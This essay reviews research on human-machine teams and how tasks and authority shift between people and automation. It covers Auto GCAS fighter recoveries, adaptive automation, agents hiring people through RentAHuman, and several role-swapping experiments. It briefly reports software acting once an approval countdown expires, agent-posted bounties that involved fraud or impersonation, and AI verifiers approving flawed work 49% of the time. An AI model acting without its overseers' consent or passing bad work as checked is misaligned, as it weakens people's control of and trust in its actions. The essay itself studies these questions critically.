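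The Florida research institute IHMC (2017) defines interdependence as the set of complementary relationships that parties rely on to manage "required or opportunistic dependencies" in joint work. A dependency is required if the task can't succeed without the partner, and opportunistic if the partner only makes success easier or more likely.

Take a small task from the control station, getting a camera close to the figure by the fence. The details below are invented.

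| Who drives the vehicle | Who can help | Observe | Predict | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software | The operator, who has heard that the track is flooded | The operator needs to see the planned route | The operator needs to know when the vehicle will leave and what it will do if it gets stuck | The operator must be able to close the track on the map or stop the vehicle |
| The operator, by hand | The software, which has data on fuel and on the other vehicles | The software needs the steering inputs and the destination | The software needs an estimate of how long the operator will keep the vehicle | A fuel warning must reach the operator in time to turn back |

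Either the person or the software can drive, so they can swap roles. But the two arrangements need different displays and data. A station built only for a human driver would make it risky to let the software drive, because the software would have no destination and could not determine whether the fuel would last.

The analysis also helps designers decide when to show information. If the operator may have to take over halfway along the route, the screen has to show the route before the swap, even though the operator doesn't yet need it to steer. A designer who asked only who drives better would probably have left the route off the screen.

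If only the operator can tell an intruder from a hiker, and only the vehicle's camera can get close enough, recognising the figure takes both of them. They can't swap roles for that task, so the designer should focus on getting a clear picture to the operator quickly.

The method doesn't specify which arrangement to use at a given moment. It also depends on the designer's judgement of what each party can do, and that judgement may go out of date as quickly as any list of abilities.

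### When a switch is worth its cost

Even if a different member would do a task better, changing over takes effort. Someone has to brief the new member, and mistakes are more likely while it catches up. A simple calculation shows how this affects the decision. Let p be the success rate of the member who has the task now, q the rate of the possible replacement, n the number of cases left, and c the cost of switching, counted in lost successes. The switch pays only if

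(q − p) × n > c

Suppose a person sorts camera images correctly 80% of the time, an agent would do so 90% of the time, and switching from the person to the agent loses the team three correct answers. With 50 images left, the agent would get 0.1 × 50 = 5 more right than the person, so the team gains two overall by switching. With 20 left, the agent would get only 2 more right, for a net loss of one. The break-even point is 30 images.

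Waiting can cancel the benefit of a change. With the same figures, if the team has 50 images left but watches 20 more to make sure that the agent is better, only 30 remain, which is the break-even point, and the team gains nothing by changing. If the person is to take the task back later, the team must make two changes, and the agent must sort more than 60 images in between for the team to benefit.

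Switching too quickly also loses successes. Suppose the rule is to switch whenever the person gets six or fewer of the last ten images right. Someone whose true rate is 80% will do that badly about 12% of the time by chance. Estimating the agent's success rate accurately matters just as much. If fog lowers that rate to 85%, the agent gains only 2.5 successes over 50 images compared with a person at 80%, which is fewer than the switch itself loses.

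In practice, losses are harder to measure than in this calculation, and success rates rarely stay constant. One missed intruder may also matter more than several false alarms. But the calculation explains why a team with good information can be right to leave a task with its weaker member, particularly near the end of a job.

### The person who is too busy to delegate

Either a person or an automated system can initiate the reassignment of a task. The title of Calhoun's *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation* (2022) indicates a preference for the person. The National Academies reported that Calhoun's review found mostly favourable results for letting the person make the change, though from a limited number of studies.

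The main argument for this preference, which the National Academies trace to van Dongen and van Maanen, is that people who make a change themselves can anticipate it and prepare. An operator who decides to steer vehicle three by hand has usually checked its position and what is ahead. If the software hands it over without being asked, the operator has to check these things while the vehicle is moving.

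Scheduling the change in advance may help operators less than letting them choose the moment. In *An assigned responsibility system for robotic teleoperation control*, operators lined up a remote robot with a valve, with some help from the software. Once the system detected the valve, it took over completely and closed it. The operators knew the sequence, but such switches could still cause them trouble.

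However, the operator may be too busy to make a change when it is most needed. Feigh and colleagues point out that delegating takes time and attention, and they cite research in which very busy people stopped planning ahead. They also describe an experiment in which the time people spent working out the best moment for each task cancelled out the gain from good timing. An operator with three alarms may therefore keep all three, even though handing over two would take only a few seconds.

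This objection is serious, but it applies mainly when a person has to notice the problem, choose a solution and carry it out unaided. Plays shorten the last step. A system that proposes a change and waits for approval, as in the Army simulator, also detects the problem. But the operator still has to read each proposal, and one who approves them all without thinking is in command in name only. The National Academies also report that Miller and colleagues recommended mixing the two approaches, leaving some changes to the person and others to the system.

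Recent work tries to record such mixtures as team design patterns, which are reusable descriptions of who does what and how the parties coordinate. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025), a paper on military command, proposes these patterns for headquarters staff who work with AI. The staff could combine patterns to suit the task. In *Designing by Degree* (2026), van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues worked out patterns for a fleet of uncrewed naval boats.

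The researchers began with two patterns. In one, the software proposed tasks and the operator selected among them. In the other, the operator set goals, and the software chose and started the tasks. Two naval experts tried both in a scenario that went from low urgency to an acute threat, and neither pattern was better throughout. The researchers then combined them into a mixed pattern, in which the software gathers and interprets information with little help but ranks possible actions for the operator to judge. It carries out routine manoeuvres by itself, such as keeping the boats clear of each other, and reports afterwards. Safety-critical actions need human approval.

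The operator can switch an action between these two modes. The team can also configure the modes before the mission and lock some critical tasks so that nobody can make them automatic once the boats have sailed. This works well for busy operators, because people make the most important decisions about authority while they still have time to think.

The rule for "human-approved" actions weakens this case, because it lets the software proceed either after explicit approval or when a visible countdown runs out. An operator who is busy with another boat and doesn't look at the screen is therefore treated as having consented. A countdown makes sense when delay is dangerous and the manoeuvre is easy to reverse. For an action that could escalate a confrontation, a design that keeps people in command would have the boat wait for explicit approval.

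van Tuijn and colleagues also list mode confusion among the pattern's disadvantages, because an operator may misunderstand who is in control when the modes can change. Two more experts preferred different levels of automation at different stages of a decision, which supports the idea of mixing them. But four experts are too few to show that crews would keep track of the modes under pressure, and the researchers have not yet fully evaluated the mixed pattern.

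## The case for full interchange, including who leads

The countdown on the naval boats already lets software act when a busy operator does nothing. Supporters of full interchange would go further and let whichever person or machine has the best information, speed or skill at that moment lead. If three alarms went off at the base, the software might rank them, send two vehicles itself, tell the operator to steer a third, and give up command when the rush is over. If a person must always command, the team can never decide faster than that person, however good its other members are.

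### When there is no time to ask

Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, based his case on time pressure in a 2003 handbook chapter, *Adaptive automation*. Suppose an engine fails while an airliner is accelerating down the runway. The pilot should stop if the plane is below the take-off decision speed, V1, and otherwise take off and then make an emergency landing. The pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand it, decide and pull back the throttles. A burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms, and the alert may be false.

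Inagaki compared the expected loss from letting the pilot decide whether to abort a takeoff after an engine-failure alert with the expected loss from letting the computer decide, counting the costs of wrong and late decisions. Far below V1, the pilot should have authority. Very close to V1, the computer should have it if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. At speeds in between, who should have authority depends on the situation. A pilot who doubts the alert has time to check it while there is plenty of runway left, but near V1 the same check may use up the distance needed to stop.

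Inagaki and two colleagues found that better cockpit displays alone did not make decisions as accurate as moving authority between the pilot and the computer did. Cockpit displays showed the words "Engine failure", which the pilot had to interpret under pressure as "stop" before V1 and "go" after it. The researchers tested showing "Go" or "Abort" instead to help the pilot decide faster.

Asking for consent can also slow the response to longer emergencies. Inagaki describes a computer simulation of a nuclear plant with a ruptured steam-generator tube. The simulated automation either waited for the operator's approval, allowed a limited time for a veto, or acted and then informed the operator. The team finished soonest, on average, when the operator had a veto, though acting first and reporting afterwards reduced the operator's mental workload the most.

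### Taking the controls of a fighter

The best working example of a machine taking command is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force uses on F-16s and other fighters. Hard turns can drain blood from pilots' brains and make them faint. Pilots can also lose track of which way is up, or concentrate so hard on a target that they forget the ground.

The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* divides such a system into a monitor, which determines whether a crash is coming, and a controller, which flies the aircraft away. The monitor continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with stored terrain heights. According to Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, the recovery starts the instant the predicted path touches the stored terrain. The autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 G, or five times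 normal gravity, until the aircraft is sure to clear the ground. It then returns control to the pilot.

The engineers had to decide how late the system should act. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, explain that pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up at their own comfort limit. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. The engineers used these flights to work out when a pilot would stop regarding an automatic recovery as a nuisance. The system acts after that point, but while the aircraft can still clear the ground. A pilot who was awake and aware of the danger would normally have pulled up by then, so the system rarely overrides a sound decision.

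Its designers also ranked its duties. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* lists them in order as do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because pilots have to be able to fly low, attack ground targets and keep close formation without the software pulling them away.

At first, the test team let pilots override the recovery at any time. They changed this because, according to NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre, an override lasting 0.3 seconds could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of height. In the later design, pilots cannot roll or turn the aircraft during a recovery, though they can pull up harder. They can still end the recovery by switching the system off with a paddle on the control stick or by pushing the stick hard enough.

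In May 2016, a student pilot fainted in a turn of more than 8 G, and the F-16 fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet. The instructor had authority over the student and knew what was wrong, but was flying another aircraft and could only shout "recover" over the radio. By the time the student came to and began to pull up, the jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) had already started the recovery.

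According to Shapiro, the system had performed 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 test flights without a failure. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli branch gave the same figures as a minimum in December 2026, when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system.

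Counting saves means judging what would have happened without the software, and experts can disagree. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* describes three incidents with another fighter, the F-22. The Air Force Safety Center counted all three as saves, while Lockheed Martin was sure of only one. The F-16 count is more convincing for cases like the student's, where the pilot was unconscious and the aircraft was seconds from the ground.

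A fatal crash in Michigan in December 2020 shows why a warning may not be enough. The pilot of an F-16 without the system became disoriented at night and dived into a forest. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) found that the aircraft's ground-warning function relied on a radar altimeter on the underside, which could not track the ground at such extreme angles, so the pilot would have received no warning from it. The aircraft was still recoverable for part of the dive. At 7,500 feet, an immediate, correct pull-up would have used about 2,000 feet of altitude.

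Lyons and colleagues worried that pilots might trust Auto GCAS too much and fly more aggressively. Two arrows on the pilot's display move together as a recovery approaches, and a pilot could use them to fly closer to the ground than before. The study drew on interviews with 15 test pilots, so it can't show how often ordinary pilots do this. The number of saves can't show it either, because it would include any pilot who flew too low while relying on the system and was then rescued. A better check would be whether pilots trigger the system more often per flying hour as they get used to it.

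### Covering for a lost member

The student's F-16 also illustrates the argument from resilience. For a few seconds the pilot could not fly the aircraft, and the machine took over. In a team with fixed roles, no other member can take over when one is unable to act.

Suppose a job has two roles, and each member has a 5% chance of dropping out during a shift. If neither can do the other's work, the team fails when either drops out, which happens with probability

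1 − 0.95² = 9.75%

If each can do both jobs, the team fails only when both drop out:

0.05² = 0.25%

That is 39 times less often, but only if the two members fail independently and each can do both jobs alone. A power cut might break the first condition by blanking the operator's screens and stopping the software at the same time. The second condition makes the machine expensive to build. Inagaki points out that a machine that trades a function with a person must be designed to replace the person completely. A machine that only assists with the function can be much simpler.

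Team members who fill in for one another must also be able to take over command. If the radio link to the operator fails, a vehicle that needs an order before every move will stay where it is. It can act without the operator only if someone has already given it that authority. The authority may only need to cover stopping safely or driving home, not deciding which alarms matter most.

A team whose people and machines could freely exchange all their work would be much harder to design. In 2022 the National Academies reported that researchers were still developing methods to analyse how work could shift fluidly between them.

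### Knowing one's own limits

Whoever assigns work needs metaknowledge, or knowledge of which tasks one can do well. If a machine can estimate its limits more accurately than people can estimate theirs, it should assign the work. Researchers call it inversion when the machine decides which cases to pass to a person, and they have tested it with image classification.

Suppose an agent has to sort 100 camera images. It is confident about 70 of them and gets 95% of those right. It is unsure about the other 30 and gets 60% right. Alone, it would average 66.5 + 18 = 84.5 correct answers. A person gets 80% right on either kind. If the agent passes the 30 doubtful images to the person, the team averages 66.5 + 24 = 90.5.

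If the person assigns the work instead, without knowing which images are easy for the agent, the advantage nearly disappears. When the person passes it 30 images at random, the agent gets about 25 right and the person gets 56 of the remaining 70. The team's total is about 81, barely better than the person alone. The members have the same skills in both arrangements, but only the agent can identify which images it is likely to get right.

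The benefit disappears if the person finds the same images hard, for example if fog blurs all 30 doubtful images and the person also gets only 60% of them right. So the agent needs estimates of both the person's accuracy and its own. Its confidence also needs to be low on the images it would get wrong, because it won't hand over any it is confident about.

Terrence Fong, Charles Thorpe and Charles Baur built an early design on this idea at the start of the 2000s. In ordinary remote driving, the robot followed a person's commands. In their "collaborative control", it could also ask the person questions, such as whether it could safely drive through something its sensors had detected as an obstacle, and then decide how to use the answer. The robot treated the person as a source of perception and judgement, and could carry on by itself if no answer came. It had to recognise when it needed help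 and what the person could usefully tell it. The robot could take the initiative on a stretch of ground, but the person still set the overall goal and was in charge of the mission.

Nicholas Jennings and colleagues proposed a broader version in 2014, which they called human-agent collectives. People and software agents would form teams and regroup as needed, passing the lead back and forth. After an earthquake, for example, software might assign rescuers to buildings, then follow the lead of a rescuer who has heard a voice under the rubble. They also called for records of where information came from and how the team used it. Without these, it would be hard to find out who had been leading when something went wrong.

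### Agents that hire people

AI agents can now assign paid work to strangers. RentAHuman, a marketplace that launched in February 2026, lets an agent hire people for jobs it cannot do itself, mostly physical ones. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* describes an agent helping to run a convention that noticed supplies were low and paid a person to deliver beer.

An agent connects to the site through a software interface and searches for people by skill, location and price. It then posts a "bounty", a task with a payment attached, and accepts one of the applicants. The platform holds the money while the person does the job and sends evidence, such as a photograph. The agent inspects the evidence and releases the payment. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes most of these steps, drawing on the company's documentation.

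The agent therefore chooses the worker, defines the task and judges the result, which is much of a manager's job. But the worker can turn the task down, and somebody usually gave the agent its task. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes a pyramid in which users give tasks to agents and agents pass them on to people. The agent at the convention could decide to order beer because a person had already decided to hold a convention and let the agent help run it.

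Registration figures can exaggerate how much hiring agents do on the platform. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) reports that the platform counted 539,000 registered workers within two weeks, and the count had passed 776,000 by the time of JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). But Semafor put the number of job advertisements at just over 11,000. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* cites an analysis of 303 bounties, only 99 of which came through the channels built for agents. Some of the tasks involved fraud or impersonation.

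*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* prefers the term escalation for such requests, because the agent is asking for something it lacks, such as information, approval or physical help. It found no general protocol that lets agents recruit people, pay them, set priorities and check their work across institutions. RentAHuman is good evidence that software can direct a person through an errand, but weak evidence for interchange, because the person who delivers the beer does not take over running the convention, and the agent could not have carried the crates.

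### Unequal partners

The main objection to full interchange is that people and machines still differ after they swap roles, including in what they can perceive. Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's path with a stored map, which does not include other aircraft, whereas a pilot might see them through the canopy. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, developed a version that also prevents mid-air collisions, but reported before test flights planned for 2022 that it lacked a suitable data link for sharing each aircraft's position with the others.

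A person can also be wrong about what the machine perceives. Inagaki gives the example of a car whose cruise control keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Suppose another car cuts in between them. If the driver assumes that the system has detected the new car, but it is still following the old one, neither the driver nor the system brakes. Before the lead can pass safely between person and machine, each needs a way to check what the other has perceived.

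People and machines also fail differently. A pilot who faints endangers one aircraft, whereas a software fault may be present in every aircraft of the same type. Computers can also act on bad data without any sign of trouble. Inagaki warns that if an unreliable computer has authority, people may have to watch it constantly on top of their other work. Full interchange could then bring back constant monitoring, the job that Fitts and colleagues thought people did worst.

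The human and the agent may even work against each other. Before an Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, in 1994, the pilot accidentally set the autopilot to abandon the landing and climb, then tried to continue down without properly cancelling that command. The autopilot treated the pilot's push on the controls as a disturbance and corrected for it, so the pilot pushed harder. Both commands came from the pilot, and the aircraft had no good way to determine which should take priority.

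Blame is also unequal, because only people can be held responsible for a bad order. On RentAHuman, the person at the top may not know what the agent has ordered, and the worker may not know what the task is for. Each could then be answerable for a result they saw only part of.

Supporters can reply that these inequalities are the reason to shift the lead between human and machine. Auto GCAS cannot plan a mission, and an unconscious pilot cannot pull up, so each should lead when the other can't. This is a good reply, but it implies that the two are not interchangeable. To take the lead, the machine needs a tested trigger and a way to hand back control, while the person needs practice and time to understand the situation.

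### General interchange or narrow transfers

Somebody also has to decide which member is best placed to lead. If the machine decides case by case, instead of following a rule people wrote beforehand, it has final authority even while a person leads, because it can take the lead back whenever it judges that it should.

Auto GCAS follows such a rule. Its designers fixed and tested the trigger, the manoeuvre and the moment when the pilot gets the controls back. Inagaki's rule for take-off would likewise limit the computer's authority to a particular decision at particular speeds. Time pressure is a much better argument for this kind of transfer than for general interchange. When an emergency leaves no time to consult a person, the team can't discuss who should lead either, so it has to settle that in advance.

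The argument from resilience justifies giving a machine standing authority to keep things safe when it loses contact with people. Competence could justify giving it more authority. An agent that sorts thousands of similar images builds a record of when it is right, and people can check that record and let the agent assign the images within limits they set.

No such record exists for new situations, where a free choice of leader would be most useful. At the north gate, the software might calculate that it should lead because it has the best map and the fastest planner, but it would have no way to detect that the operator has just heard about the lost hiker.

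## Whether changing who does what improves team performance

If reassigning tasks as the workload changes helps, teams that do it should work faster, miss less or feel less strain than teams with fixed roles. If clear roles matter more, those teams should lose time working out who does what. Few experiments compare fixed and changing roles directly, and several change more than one thing at once, so a headline figure can mislead readers who don't know what the researchers compared.

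### The average effect of moving tasks

The broadest evidence comes from *Teaming with Technology*, a meta-analysis of 35 studies that compared fixed task allocation with allocation that changed during the work. Either the system or the person could initiate the change. Changing the allocation improved task performance by about 0.35 standard deviations and safety measures by about 0.30, and reduced workload by about 0.50. Most of the safety measures were indirect, such as noticing critical events or recovering from a failure, because laboratory studies rarely produce accident rates.

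The unit is Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages relative to how much individual scores vary:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s, where J = 1 − 3 / (4N − 9)

For two separate groups, M₁ is the average score with a changing allocation, M₂ is the average without it, s is the pooled standard deviation and N is the total number of participants. J is a small correction for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. Suppose 20 operators with a fixed allocation spot 70 intruders each on average, 20 with a changing allocation spot 73.6, and the standard deviation is 10. The difference is 0.36 standard deviations, J is 0.98, and g is about 0.35.

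If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.35 means that a randomly chosen operator with a changing allocation would outperform one without it about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if changing the allocation had no effect. For the workload figure of 0.50, the equivalent is about 64%.

Some of the 35 studies compared a changing allocation with static automation, in which the machine's share of the work stays the same, while others compared it with people working by hand. Suppose operators spot 70 intruders by hand, 80 with software that always helps, and 80 with software that helps only at busy times. The changing allocation beats manual work by ten, but software that always helps does too, which means changing the allocation added nothing. Only the comparison with static automation tests whether moving tasks helps, and the meta-analysis pools both kinds of comparison. It also pools adaptive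 with adaptable allocation, so its averages can't show whether the person or the system should make the changes.

The estimates are also rough. The 95% confidence intervals run from 0.10 to 0.60 for performance, 0.05 to 0.55 for safety and 0.25 to 0.75 for workload. All three are exactly 0.50 wide, which would be unlikely for outcomes measured in different sets of studies and suggests heavy rounding. The meta-analysis has a single author and doesn't list the 35 studies. Its methods section includes a plan to report standard statistics on how much the results varied between studies, but the results section omits them. Other researchers would therefore find it hard to check the averages.

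Its account of when a changing allocation helps is still plausible. Only about half of the studies found that people worked faster or more accurately when the allocation changed. The gains tended to appear when people had a lot to do or the demands varied, and to disappear when the ordinary automation already handled the job well. Changes triggered by the person's state helped most, and those triggered by a drop in performance helped least.

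### Preassigned roles and shared tasks

Someone has to reallocate the tasks, which takes effort. In one experiment, 24 participants each worked with a teammate and used a control station to defend a base with simulated unmanned vehicles. In one arrangement, the participant acted as a supervisor and delegated tasks to the teammate. In the other, both had preassigned roles and did the tasks for those roles. Every participant completed four 30-minute trials, one for each arrangement at each of two levels of mission complexity.

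The teams with preassigned roles did better on every performance measure, and their participants had a lower workload. A supervisor has to notice each task, decide who should do it and pass it on while doing other work. A participant with a preassigned role can skip most of these steps.

This result favours clear roles, but it doesn't test swapping, because the participant and the teammate never swapped roles under either arrangement. The improvement could also have come partly from the teammate's initiative, since a teammate with its own role can presumably start work without waiting for an order.

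The same experiment compared human teammates with software ones. It found no difference in team performance, although the all-human teams communicated more and participants rated a human teammate as more trustworthy and reliable. This suggests that either could do the teammate's job, but with 24 people split between two kinds of team, the experiment could have detected only a large difference, so one kind of teammate may still have been better.

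In *Designing for Robust and Effective Teamwork in Human-Agent Teams*, Gao, Cummings and Solovey (2015) tested what happens when every member can do every task. Ten teams of three people ran simulated search-and-rescue missions in which unidentified contacts appeared on a map. An operator had to send a scouting vehicle to identify each contact as friendly or a threat. Then someone had to send a rescue vehicle to drop aid to a friendly contact, or a tactical vehicle to neutralise a threat.

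In "functional" teams, each operator controlled all the vehicles of one type and did only one type of task. In "divisional" teams, each operator had one vehicle of every type and could deal with a contact from start to finish. Every team tried both structures, with contacts appearing either every 30 seconds or in two surges. The researchers measured the average time between a contact appearing and being rescued or neutralised.

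Functional teams were faster overall and did better when contacts arrived steadily, but divisional teams did better when contacts arrived in surges. For example, if six friendly contacts needed aid at once and each drop took 40 seconds, a lone rescue specialist would need four minutes, while the tactical operator had nothing to do. Three all-round operators could finish in 80 seconds by taking two contacts each.

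In practice, operators in divisional teams often went after the same contacts. They sent two vehicles to one contact about 17 times on average, compared with about 10 times in functional teams. Two operators also tried to do the same task 3.4 times on average in divisional teams, which never happened in functional ones. The divisional teams left vehicles unused and communicated too little. In a second experiment, Gao and colleagues gave teams tools for sharing information, which reduced duplicated assignments and workload and improved performance. So part of the disadvantage of sharing tasks came from what information the operators could see, which designers can change.

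The printed statistics raise some doubt about the overall advantage of functional teams. A p value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if team structure made no difference. The paper reports a p value below 0.01 for this advantage, but the F statistic printed beside it, 1.484, corresponds to a p value of about 0.24, so one of the two must be wrong. The interaction between team structure and arrival pattern has a much larger F, 10.47, so the finding that the better structure depends on how the work arrives seems better supported.

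All the interchangeable members in this experiment were people. Software with a record of every assignment might avoid duplicating work more easily, but its human partner would still need to know what it was doing.

### An agent that can do the whole job

*Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2012) studied this problem with a simple computer game called Blocks World for Teams. A person and a software agent search nine rooms for coloured blocks and deliver them in a set order. Either can find or deliver any block. They can't see each other, and each sees only the blocks in its current room.

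The 24 participants played at four levels of agent autonomy. At the lowest level, the person directed every step, such as entering a room or picking up a block. At the next, one command covered several steps. At the third, the person could tell the agent to find a colour, and the agent chose where to search. At the highest, the person told the agent to achieve the goal, and it did everything else. The researchers programmed the agent to make no mistakes and to report only when it had finished a task.

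As the agent became more autonomous, participants found it less demanding to work with, but harder to tell what it was doing and what it would do next. Average completion times improved up to the third of the four levels of autonomy and then got worse, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.20). Johnson and colleagues also pointed out that the highest level was not the fastest for 83% of participants, but that is only two people more than the 75% expected by chance.

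The person and the agent sometimes wasted effort by both holding a block of the same colour, almost always at the highest level. The agent also kept the person from entering a room far more often at that level. Players lost ten blocks in the experiment, five at the highest level and three at the lowest, where the person had the most commands to give. When asked which team had performed best, 63% of participants chose the one at the third level and 17% the one at the highest.

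The researchers deliberately gave the team no way to share information beyond the agent's reports of finished tasks. Their results therefore apply to an autonomous agent that doesn't coordinate, and one that announced which block it was fetching might have done much better. Middle levels of autonomy have also done well in other research. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which performance improved more when agents asked for consent than under either manual control or full autonomy.

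Blocks World for Teams comes closer to testing interchangeable roles than most experiments, because the person and the agent can do the same work. But the level of autonomy stayed the same throughout each trial. At the highest level, the two worked in parallel on tasks each had chosen, and neither had to take over work the other had started.

### Changing jobs during the work

In hand-and-brain chess, one partner, the "brain", names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the other, the "hand", chooses a move with a piece of that type. Partners usually keep their roles for the whole game. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2026) paired 21 chess players with an AI and let each player choose a role before every move. The AI imitates the play of an intermediate human club player, including mistakes.

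The players switched jobs on 405 of 1,167 moves, or about 35%, and the moves after a switch were worse on average. Chess programs measure mistakes in centipawns, or hundredths of the value of a pawn. Excluding positions that one side had already practically won, the average loss was 79 centipawns after a switch and 60 otherwise. A statistical model that allowed for differences between players estimated that the loss was 29% larger after a switch.

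Switching may not have caused those mistakes, because the players chose when to switch. Some became the hand when they had too many options and wanted the AI to narrow them down. Others became the brain when they feared that the AI would lose a valuable piece. One changed approach after an early AI move lost the team a knight. Players might have made worse moves at these difficult moments even if they had kept the same job.

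Nargund and colleagues checked whether players switched in more critical positions, using a measure of how close a position is to a turning point, and found no significant difference. This doesn't rule out that players switched because they found a position hard, since a position far from a turning point can still confuse a particular player. The interviews suggest that players responded to how hard a position felt.

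Moves after a switch might also look worse because more of them are made in the player's weaker job. A player's switches alternate between hand and brain, so about half of them lead into each job. A player who prefers to be the hand will make most of their unswitched moves as the hand, but only about half of their switched ones. If that player is worse as the brain, their moves after switches will look worse even if changing jobs does no harm.

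Researchers could easily measure whether, and by how much, switching jobs worsens players' moves by having the software tell them to switch on randomly chosen turns and comparing those moves with the rest. Switching may well make play worse, since one player described the brain's job as "double thinking" because it meant choosing a piece and also guessing what the AI would do with it. But no players in the experiment kept one job for a whole game, so it can't show whether the freedom to switch helped or hurt their results.

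Soldiers had a similar freedom in an Army experiment. *A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Trade-Offs in Human-Autonomy Teams* (Mullins and Fiore, 2025) reports on 28 soldiers in two teams of 14. Each team split into two squads, each operating one crewed and two robotic combat vehicles in a simulator. Over ten missions, the soldiers kept the same basic roles of driver, gunner or commander.

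In half of the missions, they also had a support system that alerted them when it might help to switch tasks or call a play, and that included a tool for reassigning tasks. For example, a soldier could switch from driving a robotic vehicle to keeping watch for another vehicle.

Mullins and Fiore combined performance and workload in a single score:

efficiency = standardised performance − standardised workload

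The team's performance depended on how quickly it finished the mission, and each soldier rated their own workload. Standardising puts both measures on the same scale, in standard deviations above or below average. With the support system, efficiency was about half a standard deviation higher. Drivers and gunners benefited much more than commanders, who still had to judge the system's suggestions before passing them on.

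One team improved from −0.70 to 0.00, and the other only from −0.27 to −0.07. Mullins and Fiore suggest that the system helped the first team more because its members knew each other less well. That is possible, but with only two teams, any other difference between them could explain the result equally well.

The efficiency score can't show whether speed or workload improved. It rises by half a standard deviation if the team becomes that much faster with the same workload, or if workload falls by that much with no change in speed. It can even rise when a team gets slower, if the soldiers feel much less busy. Everyone on a team also shared the same mission time, so two teams running ten missions produced only 20 times, not an independent result for each of the 28 soldiers on each mission.

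The soldiers always received the alerts and the reassignment tool together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. An alert might help by drawing attention to an event, even if nobody reassigns anything. Testing each separately would show whether the soldiers benefited from moving tasks. Even then, the results would mainly be about soldiers trading work with one another, since the software only suggested changes and did not take over a soldier's role.

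### Swapping roles in practice sessions

The most impressive results for role swapping come from Nikolaidis and Shah's cross-training experiment, in which people swapped roles with the robot only during training. In the actual screw-and-drill task, people who had cross-trained moved at the same time as the robot for 5.44 seconds, 71% longer than the comparison group's 3.18 seconds. They also spent less time waiting.

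Nikolaidis and Shah reported that cross-trained participants waited 41% less than the comparison group, but their averages of 7.19 and 10.17 seconds give a reduction of 29%. The 41% figure is how much longer the comparison group waited. The robot's waiting time halved, from 9.22 seconds to 4.61.

These times come from the 20 of 36 participants who preferred to place the next screw while the robot drilled the last one, the largest group with the same strategy. Comparing people with the same strategy made sense, since someone who prefers to place all the screws first will naturally move at different times from the robot. But the result may not hold for other strategies. The researchers measured how smoothly the person and robot worked together and left completion time for later research.

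The groups differed in more than whether they swapped roles. People in the comparison group placed screws throughout the training and rated each of the robot's actions as good, neutral or bad, and the robot learned from these ratings with a different algorithm. A person who takes over the drilling shows the robot the whole preferred sequence, while a rating only indicates whether one action was acceptable. Cross-training may therefore have worked because the robot received better instructions, even if the people learned nothing from doing the robot's job.

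After cross-training, the robot's plan matched 96% of the drilling actions the person wanted, compared with 75% after training with ratings. In the group trained with ratings, some people had to wait because the robot had not learned their preference, and others waited because they were unsure what it would do next. Cross-trained participants also trusted the robot more, giving it 3.84 out of 5 for doing the right thing at the right time, compared with 2.82 in the other group.

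To isolate the effect of swapping, both groups would need to use the same learning algorithm and give the robot the same demonstrations, with only one group taking turns in the robot's role. The experiment is good evidence for this form of training on a simple job, but not for changing roles during the job.

### Experiments with current AI agents

Agents built on language models can write code, analyse data and discuss a plan, so they can take on many more roles than the agent in Blocks World for Teams. Experiments in 2026 suggest they still need a clear way of working together.

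In *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026) ran 1,482 sessions in which teams worked on data-analysis problems in a shared workspace, varying who was on the team and how the members worked together. Adding members could make the results worse when the team had no structure for coordinating. Results improved when they gave the team a shared memory and required a designated member to approve certain actions, most clearly in teams with three human roles.

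That result supports giving somebody a clear responsibility, though the shared memory may partly explain it. The larger limitation is that software played the human members. Simulated people don't get bored, resent orders or lose track of the task the way real people do, so the experiment is a better test of how a team is organised than of how people would cope with that organisation.

*TeamBench* (2026) kept three roles strictly apart. A planner worked out what to do, an executor did it and a verifier checked the result. The researchers tested AI agents and also 18 people, who completed 40 sessions alone, in mixed teams or in teams of three people. In 32 surveys about what had gone wrong, members of the all-human teams mentioned time pressure most often (17 times), followed by missing information (14). The test deliberately split the task's specification from the workspace, so the planner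 and the executor each had information that the other lacked.

Strict roles therefore create coordination problems too. Divisional teams in the search-and-rescue experiment duplicated work because their roles overlapped, while the *TeamBench* teams struggled partly because their roles cut members off from information. Swapping roles might help if it gave a member access to what a colleague knew, but a shared document might also help, and *TeamBench* didn't compare the two.

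The AI agents were weakest at checking work. As verifiers, they had a false-accept rate of 49%, meaning they often approved work they should have rejected. People rarely attributed their own failures to missed checks, but this can't be compared with the agents' rate, because a verifier who overlooks a mistake may never find out. The agents' result is a reason not to treat every role as equally suitable for an agent. For example, a team might safely let an agent write the code but still want a person to check it.

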